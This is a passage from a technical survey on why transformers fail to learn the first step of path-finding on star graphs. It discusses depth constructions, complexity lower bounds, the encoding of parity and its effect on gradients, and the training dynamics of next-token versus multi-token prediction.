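A five-node arm therefore takes five layers and a 20-node arm takes eight. Each is two more than doubling needs on the star graph alone. The construction also needs vectors that can hold a whole set of nodes, so their length grows with the number of nodes.

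It also assumes attention without a mask. In a forward-only network, the position of 7 3, the sixth pair, could add node 9 to its set from the fourth pair but could not then add node 1, because 9 1 comes seventh. The horizons in the table are therefore not guaranteed for the networks that fail on the star graph.

### Limits at a fixed depth

All these constructions need more layers as arms get longer. Frydenlund doubts that any fixed number of layers could handle every arm length but has no proof. The closest results come from Sanford and colleagues, who compare transformers with a model of parallel computing. In this model, an input too large for any one machine is split among many, and in each round every machine processes what it has and sends messages to the others. Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer without a mask can imitate such a system with one more layer than the number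 of rounds, if its vectors are long enough. They also show that the machines can imitate a transformer, masked or not, in a number of rounds proportional to its depth.

This lets them apply a conjecture about parallel computing to transformers. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that telling one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes takes a number of rounds at least proportional to log N. If it is true, following k links takes a number of layers at least proportional to log k, so doubling is close to the best possible. The result applies as k grows with the input, and only when the number of heads times the vector length grows more slowly than k.

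Real networks can fail to meet the lower bound's condition on width. If the vector at one position is as long as the whole input, that position can collect every token, and its feed-forward network, which the theory allows to compute any function, can then compute the answer. The edges of a graph with two arms of 20 nodes take up 76 node tokens, and GPT-2 Large's vectors have 1,280 entries, so the lower bound does not apply to GPT-2 Large on this graph.

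Sanford and colleagues also prove a limit for recurrent networks, including Mamba. To follow k links through an input of N tokens, these networks need either k layers or a width at least proportional to N/k⁶. In the running example, where k = 3, N/k⁶ is far below one, so this limit can't explain Mamba's failure either.

The general graph connectivity problem is to decide whether a path joins two given nodes. Sanford and colleagues show that transformers without a mask can solve it with depth proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between connected nodes. A fixed depth is probably not enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show that fixed-depth circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose numbers have about log N bits. These circuits have gates that can count how many of their inputs are on, and the problems they can solve form the class TC⁰. Tesfaye and colleagues cite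 Merrill and Sabharwal's result as proof that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve connectivity.

However, that conclusion also requires connectivity to lie outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved. Connectivity in undirected graphs is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log N, so if it were in TC⁰, every other such problem would be too. Most researchers think this unlikely.

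AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so we need to check whether these two assumptions still stand. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (December 2025) still treated the two-cycle conjecture as unproved. It also cited a proof that the conjecture is true if and only if some problem solvable with logarithmic memory takes at least about log N rounds on parallel machines.

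The closest new result is a proof that random choices add no power to computation with logarithmic memory, which Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists among the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026. The proof does not show that TC⁰ contains these problems or that parallel machines can solve them in fewer rounds. The results that Aaronson (2026) celebrates in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, such as the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, concern other questions. Both assumptions therefore appear to stand. If either proved false, the lower bounds that depend on it would no longer be justified, but the constructions would still work because they don't depend on unproved assumptions.

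### Which star graphs fit into real networks

Stepping back one node at a time along a 20-node arm takes 19 layers. GPT-2 Large has enough layers for this, with 36, but GPT-Mini has only 12. Doubling would need six layers, but under the causal mask it may require more heads or longer vectors than GPT-Mini has.

With two arms, GPT-Mini can instead search from both ends at once. Layer 1 prepares as before. In layer 2, the answer position takes one step back from the goal and looks up both neighbours of the start, using one head that favours earlier pairs and another that favours later ones. Each later layer moves one step further back from the goal and one step further out along both arms, and the position keeps track of which neighbour each arm began with. In the running example, the backward search reaches 9 in layer 3, and the outward searches reach 9 and 2. The arm that reached 9 began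 with 3, so 3 is the correct first step. These searches all happen at the answer position, so the mask does not interfere. The method needs (l + 1)/2 layers, rounded up.

| Nodes on an arm | Stepping back | Working from both ends | Doubling without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 layers | 3 layers | 3 layers |
| 10 | 9 layers | 6 layers | 5 layers |
| 20 | 19 layers | 11 layers | 6 layers |
| 40 | 39 layers | 21 layers | 7 layers |

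GPT-Mini therefore has enough layers for two arms of 20 nodes, with one to spare. Both of Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers and the six-layer network that Frydenlund trained have enough layers for any number of five-node arms. A lack of depth can't explain why any of these networks choose the first step at random. It also can't explain why Xu and colleagues' large pretrained models got no further than five or six nodes, since stepping back along a seven-node arm takes only six layers. Frydenlund also tried a larger forward-only network, in case more layers made a solution easier to find, but it still failed, and it overfitted more often.

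On 40-node arms, GPT-2 Large could still work from both ends if there are two arms, but GPT-Mini has too few layers for that. Only some form of doubling could fit in GPT-Mini's layers, and it is an open question whether the model has enough heads and long enough vectors to do this under the mask. Limited expressive power therefore cannot explain failure on graphs with two arms of up to 20 nodes or with any number of five-node arms. These include every graph on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers scored at chance.

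## Parity and the difficulty of learning the first step

Weights that solve these graphs exist, but networks still choose the first step at random, even when trained only on that step. One explanation is that partial progress doesn't lower the loss. In the running example, a network that has learned two of the three backward lookups predicts node 3 no better than one that has learned none, so the loss doesn't guide it towards the third. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this argument informally. Hu and colleagues support it by showing that a star graph can encode parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Parity is the standard example of a function that is easy to compute but hard to learn by gradient descent.

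### No credit for partial progress

Bachmann and Nagarajan treat the solution as a chain of small routines. Each routine takes a node and returns another, and for every link the network has to find the right routine in a set C of candidates. One candidate might find a node in the edge list and return the token one place before it, while another might return the token two places before it. Only one of the candidates leads from a node to its predecessor on the arm.

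A chain of l routines gives |C|^l combinations. With ten candidates for each routine, there are 1,000 combinations for the three lookups in the running example and 10¹⁸ for the 18 lookups on a 20-node arm. If the first routine returns the wrong node, the later routines start from that node, and the output is arbitrary even if the later routines are all correct. The loss on the first step therefore separates the one fully correct combination from all the others but doesn't rank the others. According to Proposition 3 in their paper, learning from this token alone takes time at least proportional to |C|^l.

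The proposition assumes that each routine has a discrete output and that a single wrong routine spoils the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer no formal proof, and they list several exceptions:

- Pretraining may already have taught the network to find paths step by step.
- The network may have a bias towards repeating one routine. The star graph needs the same lookup at every link, so such a network would have to try only |C| candidates.
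- The arm may be so short that |C|^l is a manageable number.
- The graph may have so few edges that the network can memorise solutions.

An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so nothing in its design makes it repeat a routine. The exception for small graphs is more troubling. Renaming the nodes doesn't change where the first step stands in the edge list, so a network could store the position to copy the answer from for every order of the edges. The running example has eight edges, which allow 8! = 40,320 orders. With 200,000 training problems, each order comes up about five times on average. Bachmann and Nagarajan do not make this calculation. By their own criteria, the smallest graph they tested should be learnable, both because it needs only three lookups and because its orders are few enough to memorise, but their networks failed on it.

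Partial progress in tracing the path does not improve a solver's odds of choosing the right first step. Suppose a solver of the running example sees every edge except 3 9 and 8 2. It can trace the path back from the goal, 4, to 1 and then to 9, and it can see that the start leads to 3 and 8. But 3 and 8 are equally likely to lead to 9.

The same holds for any star graph. The edges that don't touch the start fall into l − 2 levels according to their distance from it. A solver that ignores all the edges in even one level picks the correct first step with probability exactly 1/d, because each of the start's d neighbours is equally likely to be correct given the remaining edges.

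### How a star graph encodes parity

Hu and colleagues build a star graph from a string of bits so that the first step reveals the string's parity. The graph has two arms. Its start is node 0, and its other nodes are 1 to n and −1 to −n. Edges lead from 0 to both 1 and −1. After that, each bit decides how one level connects to the next:

- If bit i is 0, the edges run straight, from i to i + 1 and from −i to −(i + 1).
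- If bit i is 1, the edges cross, from i to −(i + 1) and from −i to i + 1.

The goal is always node n. With n = 4 and the bits 1, 0, 1, the graph looks like this:

```
          x1 = 1      x2 = 0      x3 = 1
      1 ---.   .--- 2 ------- 3 ---.   .--- 4   goal
     /      \ /                     \ /
    0        X                       X
     \      / \                     / \
     -1 ---'   '-- -2 ------ -3 ---'   '-- -4
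```

The arm that begins at 1 runs 1, −2, −3, 4. Its sign changes at the first crossing, stays the same at the straight level and changes back at the second crossing, so this arm reaches the goal and the first step is 1. Changing any one of the three bits would add or remove a crossing and make the first step −1.

The same reasoning proves the general case. The arm starting at 1 changes sign once for every bit that is 1, and the arm starting at −1 always has the opposite sign. The arm starting at 1 therefore ends at n if the number of changes is even and at −n if it is odd. So the first step towards n is 1 if the parity is even and −1 if it is odd.

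The theorem is stated for a string of n bits, but n levels have only n − 1 connections between them, so the construction uses only n − 1 bits. One more node on each arm would make room for the last bit. In the star-graph notation used here, n equals l − 1, so G(2, l) encodes a parity of l − 2 bits, which is three bits for five-node arms and 18 bits for 20-node arms.

### Why gradients carry little information about parity

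In learning theory, parity problems usually have examples that are strings of b bits, each labelled with the parity of a subset of its bits that the learner doesn't know. Let sᵢ = 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the sᵢ, modulo 2.

Suppose the strings 110 and 011 have label 1 and 001 has label 0. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₃ = 0. Working back from the last equation gives s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0, so the label is the second bit. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, does this for strings of any length b. The number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to b, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*.

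Gaussian elimination combines individual examples exactly, whereas gradient descent averages small corrections over many examples, so it picks up features that correlate with the label. With parity, no group of bits that leaves out a relevant bit correlates with the label, because without that bit, even and odd are equally likely.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Let h be the target parity, with value +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w. With the squared loss, the network minimises

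$$F_h(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(p_w(x)-h(x))^2\big],$$

where the average runs over all strings x with equal probability. Write g(x) for the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla F_h(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_w(x)\,g(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\,g(x)\big].$$

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures how strongly the parity correlates with each weight's derivative.

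There are 2^b possible subsets and so 2^b possible parities. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings, which makes their correlation zero. Mathematically, they behave like perpendicular axes. The squared projections of a vector onto perpendicular axes of length one can't add up to more than the vector's own squared length. For the derivative gⱼ of a single weight, this means

$$\sum_{h}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g_j(x)]\big)^2\le \mathbb{E}_x\big[g_j(x)^2\big].$$

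The 2^b parities share this limited total, so the average parity gets at most a fraction 2^−b of it. Adding up all the weights gives

$$\frac{1}{2^b}\sum_h\Big\|\nabla F_h(w)-\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_w(x)\,g(x)\big]\Big\|^2\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\|g(x)\|^2}{2^b}.$$

The left side is the average squared length of the part of the gradient that depends on the target, so that part's typical length shrinks like 2^(−b/2). It is at most about 35 percent of the typical length of g for three bits, 0.2 percent for 18 bits and 0.003 percent for 30 bits. For long strings, the gradient is almost the same whichever parity the network is supposed to learn.

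The bound applies to every architecture and every setting of the weights, so it also holds for deeper or wider networks. It also covers some classification losses, including the logistic loss, the two-option version of the loss used on the star graph. In an experiment with random subsets, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10b units. Learning became harder as the strings grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing in a reasonable time.

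The signal is very small, but it isn't zero. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the bound doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, cannot learn parity. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual inputs.

Gradient descent can learn parity on some networks. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) describes earlier proofs that a carefully designed network can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, while it trains. A proof that gradient descent fails on parity therefore has to restrict something, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the precision of the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues restrict the precision by assuming, in the formal version of their result,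 that each gradient has a tiny, arbitrary error.

### The full parity and the starting weights

The star graph encodes the full parity, which counts every bit. With no unknown subset, there is only one possible target instead of 2^b, so the bound above no longer usefully limits the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the difficulty lies in the random choice of subset, and that a suitable recurrent network is known to solve the full parity.

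Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite that paper as evidence that the full parity is hard for gradient-based training. They also cite Abbe and Boix-Adserà for a conjecture that learning it takes exponentially many samples and computations. But Abbe and Boix-Adserà's main result on strings of bits suggests the opposite, at least for weak learning, which means doing noticeably better than a trivial guess. Fully connected networks can weakly learn a function efficiently if and only if it correlates noticeably with the parity of a few bits or of all but a few bits. The full parity meets this condition because it leaves out no bits.

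*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) later found that the answer depends on the initial weights. If each hidden-layer weight is set randomly to +1 or −1, a two-layer network with enough neurons learns the full parity perfectly, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of b. If the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the same network stays at chance unless training runs for exponentially many steps.

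Starting weights of +1 and −1 help so much because each hidden neuron's weighted sum of the bits then determines the parity before training begins. If the b bits are also written as +1 and −1, their parity is their product. Each neuron's sum equals b minus twice the number of places where the bit and the weight differ. Whether that number is even or odd determines the parity, apart from a sign that is fixed for each neuron. Training therefore only has to teach the output layer to compute the parity from these sums. With Gaussian weights, each bit contributes a different amount, so the sum no longer gives the number of differences.

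The advantage is sensitive to the choice of starting weights. When Abbe and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 50-bit strings, accuracy fell as they added more Gaussian noise to starting weights of +1 and −1. Training also failed with starting weights chosen from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

Shoshani and Shamir proved that networks with Gaussian starting weights have difficulty learning any sufficiently large fixed parity, including the parity of all the input bits. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step. Such a network needs only b + 1 hidden neurons to represent the parity of b bits. Yet training leaves it with almost no correlation with the target unless the number of steps, or some other setting, is exponentially large, so this is a proven failure of optimisation.

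These results make it reasonable to call the full parity hard for networks with ordinary starting weights, but they don't cover the star graph. Both concern fully connected networks that read the bits directly, whereas a transformer reads a shuffled list of edges. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem also requires at least 30 bits, and a graph with 20-node arms encodes only 18.

### Sensitivity and globality

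Sensitivity is also a way to describe why parity is hard. It is the number of single changes to an input that would each change the output. A parity of b bits has sensitivity b, the highest possible, because changing any bit changes the answer. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of the input sit at isolated points in weight space. Small changes to the weights destroy the function, so gradient descent has few partly correct solutions nearby through which to approach it.

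The first step in a two-arm star graph is sensitive in a similar way. In the running example, replacing the edges 3 9 and 8 2 with 3 2 and 8 9 changes the first step from 3 to 8. Each of the l − 2 levels has one such exchange, which corresponds to flipping one bit of the encoded parity.

Frydenlund's sensitivity conjecture instead concerns the answer's dependence on a single token, the goal. That dependence alone can't make a task hard, because a function that copies one bit of its input also depends entirely on a single token, and networks learn it easily. Frydenlund's later experiments gave the conjecture little support, although they did not rule it out.

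Sensitivity suits strings of independent bits better than edge lists, in which each node name constrains the others. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), by Abbe, Bengio and others, extends sensitivity and related ideas to such inputs with a measure called the globality degree. This is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that together give any information about the answer beyond what token counts reveal. The proposed "globality barrier" is that ordinary transformers cannot efficiently learn even to beat chance when this number is large.

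By the argument about hidden levels, a star-graph solver that knows all the neighbours of the start still needs at least one edge from each of the other l − 2 levels before it can prefer one neighbour to another. This requirement grows with arm length, so the barrier predicts difficulty on long arms. On a five-node arm, however, three well-chosen edges are enough, so the measure gives no clear reason for failure there.

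### Learning parity through intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if training also rewards partial results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to give the parity of the slopes in k small images, each showing a line that sloped either up or down. The first network learned only from the final answer, while the second also received the correct slope for each image. The second did far better after 2,500 iterations than the first did after 20,000. The gap grew rapidly with k, until the first network made no visible progress.

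The same idea works within parity itself. Instead of asking for the parity of the whole string at once, one can ask for a running total:

$$t_1=x_1,\qquad t_i=t_{i-1}+x_i \pmod 2.$$

For the bits 1, 0, 1, the running totals modulo 2 are 1, 1, 0. If training supplies the correct previous total, each new total is the parity of just two bits, the previous total and the next input bit. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that networks can efficiently learn parities of a small, fixed number of bits, so supplying the totals turns one hard problem into a series of easy ones.

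Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) generalised this result in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. As Bachmann and Nagarajan summarise it, otherwise unlearnable multi-hop tasks become learnable by next-token prediction when the training text spells out each hop before the answer.

This result relies on teacher forcing, which removes useful signal on the star graph. The two cases differ in the order of their tokens. In the graph drawn above, the path from the goal back to the start is 4, −3, −2, 1, 0. The signs of the nodes before the start are plus, minus, minus, plus, and each change of sign marks a bit that is 1. The reversed path is therefore a running total of the parity. When the same nodes are written forwards, the network has to give the final result first and receives the intermediate steps only afterwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same point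 by describing the reversed path as a chain of thought that the standard task doesn't provide before the first step.

### How much of the failure parity explains

Hu and colleagues prove that any method for solving star graphs can be used to compute parity. This alone doesn't show that star graphs are hard, because a very short program can compute parity. The argument depends on the difficulty of learning parity carrying over to learning star graphs, and the reduction supports that step less strongly than it appears to.

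The bound for unknown subsets doesn't apply to star graphs. Converting such a problem into star graphs would require already knowing the subset, because only the 1 bits in the subset should become crossings. Full parity can be converted, since every 1 becomes a crossing. But the known proofs that it is hard to learn depend on the architecture and on how the network reads the bits, and the conversion changes both.

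The constructed graphs are also very rare. In them, nodes i and −i are always i steps from the start, whereas experiments use random node names. If G(2, 5) uses exactly nine names, there are 9! = 362,880 combinations of graph and goal. The construction with goal 4 produces only eight of them, or one in 45,360. A network could fail on all eight and still have nearly perfect accuracy on random graphs.

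We can answer this objection with random renaming. If we take a graph built from a string of bits, rename all its nodes at random and shuffle its edges, we get a typical random star graph with two arms. A network that solves most random graphs would therefore solve this one too, and undoing the renaming would recover the parity. In this sense, every two-arm graph contains a parity of l − 2 bits, not just the rare ones in the proof.

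But renaming also hides the bits. In the constructed graph, a network can read the second bit from the edge that leaves node 2, but in a random graph it has to trace an arm to find which edges belong to the second level. Finding the bits takes the same kind of lookups as solving the task, so a random star graph may be harder to learn than the parity problem it contains.

The sizes of these parities show where the explanation fits. The last column gives results from training on the first step alone. The results for four-node arms are from Xu and colleagues, and the others are from Bachmann and Nagarajan.

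| Graph | Bits in the parity | Possible strings | First step trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(2, 4) | 2 | 4 | learned |
| G(2, 5) | 3 | 8 | chance (50.2 percent) |
| G(2, 20) | 18 | 262,144 | chance (50.4 percent) |

For 20-node arms, parity is a plausible obstacle. A random subset of 30 bits contains 15 on average, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' simple network failed to learn a parity of that size. The comparison is loose because that network also had to find which bits mattered, but a transformer on a random star graph has to do a similar search.

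For five-node arms, parity can't be the main obstacle. A three-bit parity has only eight inputs, and a network with four hidden neurons can represent it. Theorems about exponential growth concern what happens as strings get longer, so they don't explain a sharp break between two bits and three. Hu and colleagues don't discuss the size of the encoded parity, and they give the same explanation for G(2, 5) as for G(2, 20).

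Extra arms don't change the number of levels. With five arms there are still three levels, but each one rearranges five routes instead of switching two, which gives a network more possibilities to distinguish.

One of Frydenlund's experiments also suggests that something other than parity makes the small graphs hard. Forward-only transformers could learn small star graphs when the edges of each arm kept their order in the list, even though they were mixed with edges from other arms. Keeping this order left the encoded parity the same but changed how easily a masked network could join one edge to the next.

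## Training dynamics under next-token and two-token prediction

Parity explains little about the failure on five-node arms, so this section examines how gradient descent changes the weights. Huang and colleagues calculate these changes for a transformer small enough to analyse by hand, on star graphs with two arms of three nodes. They compare next-token prediction with two-token prediction, which trains a network to predict the next two tokens from the same prefix. At test time, both networks generate one token at a time, using only their next-token output.

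### A circuit that finds the first step

Their worked example is the input 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The first eight tokens are the edges 3 7, 6 0, 7 2 and 3 6, and the last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The arms are 3 7 2 and 3 6 0, and the second ends at the goal, so the answer is 3 6 0. The input already ends with the start, so the network only has to predict the first step, 6, and then the goal, 0.

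The transformer has two layers, with one attention head each and no feed-forward networks. It stores the name and the position of each token in separate vectors, and it keeps the output of each layer apart instead of adding it to what came before. This design is known as a disentangled transformer. The following circuit finds the first step:

- In layer 1, every position attends to the position just before it. Position 10, the start, picks up the goal, 0, from position 9. Position 4, the 0 in the edge 6 0, picks up 6.
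- In layer 2, position 10 looks for other places where node 0 appears. It finds position 4 and retrieves the 6 that layer 1 stored there.

The goal also matches its own copy at position 9, so layer 2 needs a negative weight for that position.

In layer 1, one attention head that attends one position back can both join the two nodes of an edge and fetch the goal, but only because the goal comes directly before the start. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's format, an equals sign separates the goal from the start of the answer, so the same head would still join the two nodes but would no longer fetch the goal.

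To write the two outputs as formulas, let Z be the matrix whose ten rows represent the input nodes. Let A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾ be the attention matrices of the two layers, where row i holds the weights that position i gives to all positions. Then

$$p_{\text{next}}=A^{(2)}_{10}\,A^{(1)}Z,\qquad p_{\text{second}}=A^{(1)}_{10}\,Z .$$

The next-token output depends on both layers, while the second-token output depends only on layer 1. Huang and colleagues chose this arrangement after they trained a less restricted version and saw which parts each output used.

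They also give weights for the circuit. A single number γ sets how strongly layer 1 attends to the preceding position and layer 2 to a matching node. Position 10 then gives its predecessor an attention weight of e^γ/(e^γ + 9), which is 0.9996 for γ = 10. The network can therefore represent the solution for the first step, but whether training finds it remains open.

### Next-token training from zero weights

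Theorem 3 of the paper concerns the first gradient of next-token training. All weights start at zero, and the layer 1 score between two positions depends only on the distance between them. Let w(k) be the score for the position k places back. The circuit requires w(1) to grow much larger than the other scores.

With zero weights, layer 2 spreads its attention equally over all ten positions. The probability of the correct first step is then

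$$\mu=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}a_r,$$

where a_r is the share of its layer 1 attention that position r gives to copies of the first step. Let u_j be 1 if token j is the first step and 0 otherwise. Raising w(1) slightly changes a_r at the rate

$$\frac{\partial a_r}{\partial w(1)}=\frac1r\Big(u_{r-1}-\frac1r\sum_{j\le r}u_j\Big).$$

Looking one place back therefore helps at position r only if the first step stands there, and otherwise it takes attention away from the places where the first step does stand. At position 10 it can never help, because the preceding token is the goal. Huang and colleagues find that the contributions from the other positions nearly cancel when they average over random graphs, which leaves

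$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial w(1)}\Big]=\frac1{10}\Big(\frac1{648}-\frac1{100}\Big)<0 .$$

The derivative is positive for every larger distance. They conclude that next-token training pushes layer 1 away from the preceding position. The circuit needs that position to identify the goal, but the next-token loss at position 10 rewards only finding the first step itself.

The sign of this result depends on an approximation. The loss is −log μ, so each graph's gradient contains a factor 1/μ, and μ differs between graphs, but the proof uses the same μ for all graphs. It also counts the first step once in the edge list, although it appears twice, here in 3 6 and 6 0. In the worked example, ∂μ/∂w(1) is +0.0023, so next-token training would raise w(1). The two copies of the first step can occupy 12 combinations of positions, and w(1) rises in eight of them. The exact average over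 all 12 also slightly favours raising w(1).

The proof also leaves out the loss on the second answer token, which next-token training includes. The correct second token is the goal, which is still at position 9, so this part of the loss raises w(1) more strongly.

These corrections don't show that next-token training finds the circuit. The first gradient also raises other scores, some of them by more than w(1), and Huang and colleagues found no sign of the circuit in their reduced network after next-token training. But the theorem doesn't explain that result, because it covers only the very start of training, and its sign is doubtful even there. A weaker version of the argument still holds. While layer 2 is untrained, it averages over all positions, so layer 1 receives only an imprecise signal about where position 10 should attend.

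### What the second token adds

Two-token prediction avoids the blur because the second-token output doesn't pass through layer 2. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. With three-node arms, the second token is the goal, which always appears at position 9 and also appears once in the edge list, at a position that varies between graphs.

At the start of training, position 10 gives every position a weight of 1/10, so each of the two copies of the goal gets half the credit. The score w(1) rises at a rate of 1/2 − 1/10 = 0.4. A larger distance leads to the goal in one graph out of eight on average, so its score changes at an average rate of 1/16 − 1/10 = −0.0375. By Theorem 2, w(1) keeps increasing relative to the other scores until position 10 attends only to its predecessor.

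This loss sends a gradient only to the attention of position 10. Position 4 also learns to attend to position 3 because the proof assumes that attention scores depend only on the distance between positions. Rotary position encoding, a common method in language models, motivates this assumption. Without the assumption, position 10 would learn to retrieve the goal, but this loss would not train the other positions to join the edges.

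In the second phase, layer 1 stays fixed and layer 2 trains on the first step using only the next-token loss. Position 4 now stores node 6, and no other position in the edge list stores it where it matches the goal. Gradient descent therefore strengthens matches between identical nodes and weakens attention to position 9, until layer 2 completes the circuit. Once layer 1 is in place, the next-token loss is enough to learn the rest, even from zero weights.

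The theorem makes training much simpler than it is in practice:

- Most blocks of the weight matrices are fixed at zero, and each output reads from one fixed place.
- Layer 1 can't match nodes by name, only by distance.
- All trainable weights start at zero, whereas ordinary networks start with random weights.
- The two phases run one after the other, each with its own loss, whereas real training minimises all the losses together.
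- The arms have three nodes, so the circuit needs only one backward lookup.

### The error that remains

The circuit predicts the first step correctly but not the goal. For the second answer token, Huang and colleagues replace the start at position 10 with node 6. Layer 1 still fetches 0 from position 9, and layer 2 still finds the edge 6 0, so the circuit would output 6 again and write 3 6 6 instead of 3 6 0.

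Their paper is inconsistent about how much loss this causes. Corollary 1 gives a total loss that shrinks like e^(−γ), but its proof bounds only two of the three terms, those for the first step and for the second-token output. In a remark after Theorem 1, they acknowledge an error in the third term, the next-token loss for the goal. Corollary 2 puts that term at γ plus a constant. It has a weight of one quarter, so the total loss grows roughly like γ/4 as attention becomes sharper.

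The gradient of this error is not exponentially small, so the same remark's argument that the error does no harm also fails. If f is the probability of the goal, the derivative of −log f is the derivative of f divided by −f. Sharp attention makes the derivative of f about as small as e^(−γ), but f is just as small, so the two cancel. For the layer 2 weight that lets position 10 attend to itself, the derivative of −log f stays near −1/3 however large γ becomes.

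The circuit is a stationary point for the two losses in Theorem 2, but not for the full loss. A network that minimises all three terms must also learn when to output the goal, and the theory doesn't describe how it learns this.

### From three-node arms to longer ones

Oddly, in the theory, the failure occurs with three-node arms. Xu and colleagues exclude these arms from their experiments because the first step is directly connected to the goal, so a network can find it by simple pattern matching, as an induction head does. Bachmann and Nagarajan's definition of the task allows arms this short.

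The failure at this length probably comes from the reduced network. Xu and colleagues' small, ordinary transformer (eight layers, 1.6 million parameters) learned most graphs with four-node arms from the first step alone, without a second token. To do this, it had to join the edges and make two backward lookups.

An ordinary transformer also adds each layer's output to a running total, so its next-token output can use layer 1's output directly. The reduced network lacks this path. Its training data were also unusually favourable, because ten node names allow only 725,760 possible inputs and Huang and colleagues trained it on a million examples. Next-token training failed even though the network had seen most of the possible inputs, which suggests a very limited network rather than a hard task.

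The missing part of the circuit can't be the cause of failure on longer arms. To follow an edge from 3 to 9, a forward-only transformer has to store at the position of 9 that 3 came before it, which is the same link to the preceding position that Theorem 3 concerns. Networks trained on five-node arms follow edges almost perfectly, so they must have learned this link or something equivalent, but they still choose the first step at random. Three-node arms are different because the only token after the first step is the goal, which the network can copy from the question, so next-token training gives it no reason to learn to follow edges.

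The account of two-token prediction doesn't carry over directly either. On the five-node arm 7 3 9 1 4, the second token after the start is 9, not the goal, 4. A network can't copy 9 from the question, and finding it takes two backward lookups from the goal.

Two-token prediction, however, provides a series of easier problems on such an arm. After 7 3 9, the second token to predict is the goal. After 7 3, it is node 1, one lookup back from the goal. After 7, it is node 9, two lookups back. Choosing the first step, node 3, takes three lookups. A network could learn the backward search in this order. But it could also find node 1 by following two edges forwards from 3, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

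Two-token prediction has a large effect in ordinary transformers, whatever the mechanism. Huang and colleagues trained a network with 16 million parameters on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 examples, accuracy averaged over three runs reached 100 percent under two-token prediction but stayed at 50 percent under next-token prediction.

A larger network, with eight layers, eight heads per layer and 25 million parameters, was trained on a million graphs with five arms of five nodes. With next-token training, it solved 97 percent of the training problems but 20 percent of new ones, which is chance. With training on three tokens at a time, it solved 100 percent of both. When choosing the first step, the network trained on three tokens attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4, while the next-token network attended mainly to the start, in layers 7 and 8.

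Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the backward circuit, but it is weaker evidence, because every correct method has to use the goal somehow. The attention maps would identify the method as backward search only if they showed the network tracing the path back from the goal one node at a time.

### Trees, logic and arithmetic

On the star graph, predicting a second token both weakens the edge-following shortcut and adds training signal. Huang and colleagues designed a task on binary trees to separate these effects. The path forks at every node before the last, so following an edge no longer determines the next node and the shortcut doesn't work.

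Next-token prediction improved on this task with more data or parameters, but multi-token prediction did better in most settings. The advantage was clearest when data were scarce or the network was small. The paper concludes that multi-token prediction does more than disable the shortcut.

The results on trees support this conclusion, but the extra forks have two effects. They remove the shortcut, and they also give next-token training real choices to learn from after the first step. A fork near the goal needs fewer backward lookups than one near the start, so each tree contains a series of easier problems. The improvement in next-token prediction therefore doesn't show that the shortcut caused the failure on the star graph. Huang and colleagues also note that a network with about 10 million parameters, trained on half a million examples, might memorise every possible tree problem, so they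 give more weight to the comparisons with little data.

Two other tasks require a solver to work out much of the solution before writing its first token. In Countdown, it must combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target, for example 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. In 3-SAT, it must choose true or false for each variable so that all the given logical conditions hold. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

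| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain on 3-SAT is large, but the problems are small. Each has 45 clauses over seven variables, so there are only 128 possible assignments. A network that predicts seven tokens at once gets a training signal on roughly the whole assignment before it has seen any of it. On Countdown, predicting a second token makes almost no difference, and predicting seven adds less than five points. The Countdown figures are each network's best at any time during training, while the 3-SAT figures come from the end of training.

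### When the network has to remember the graph

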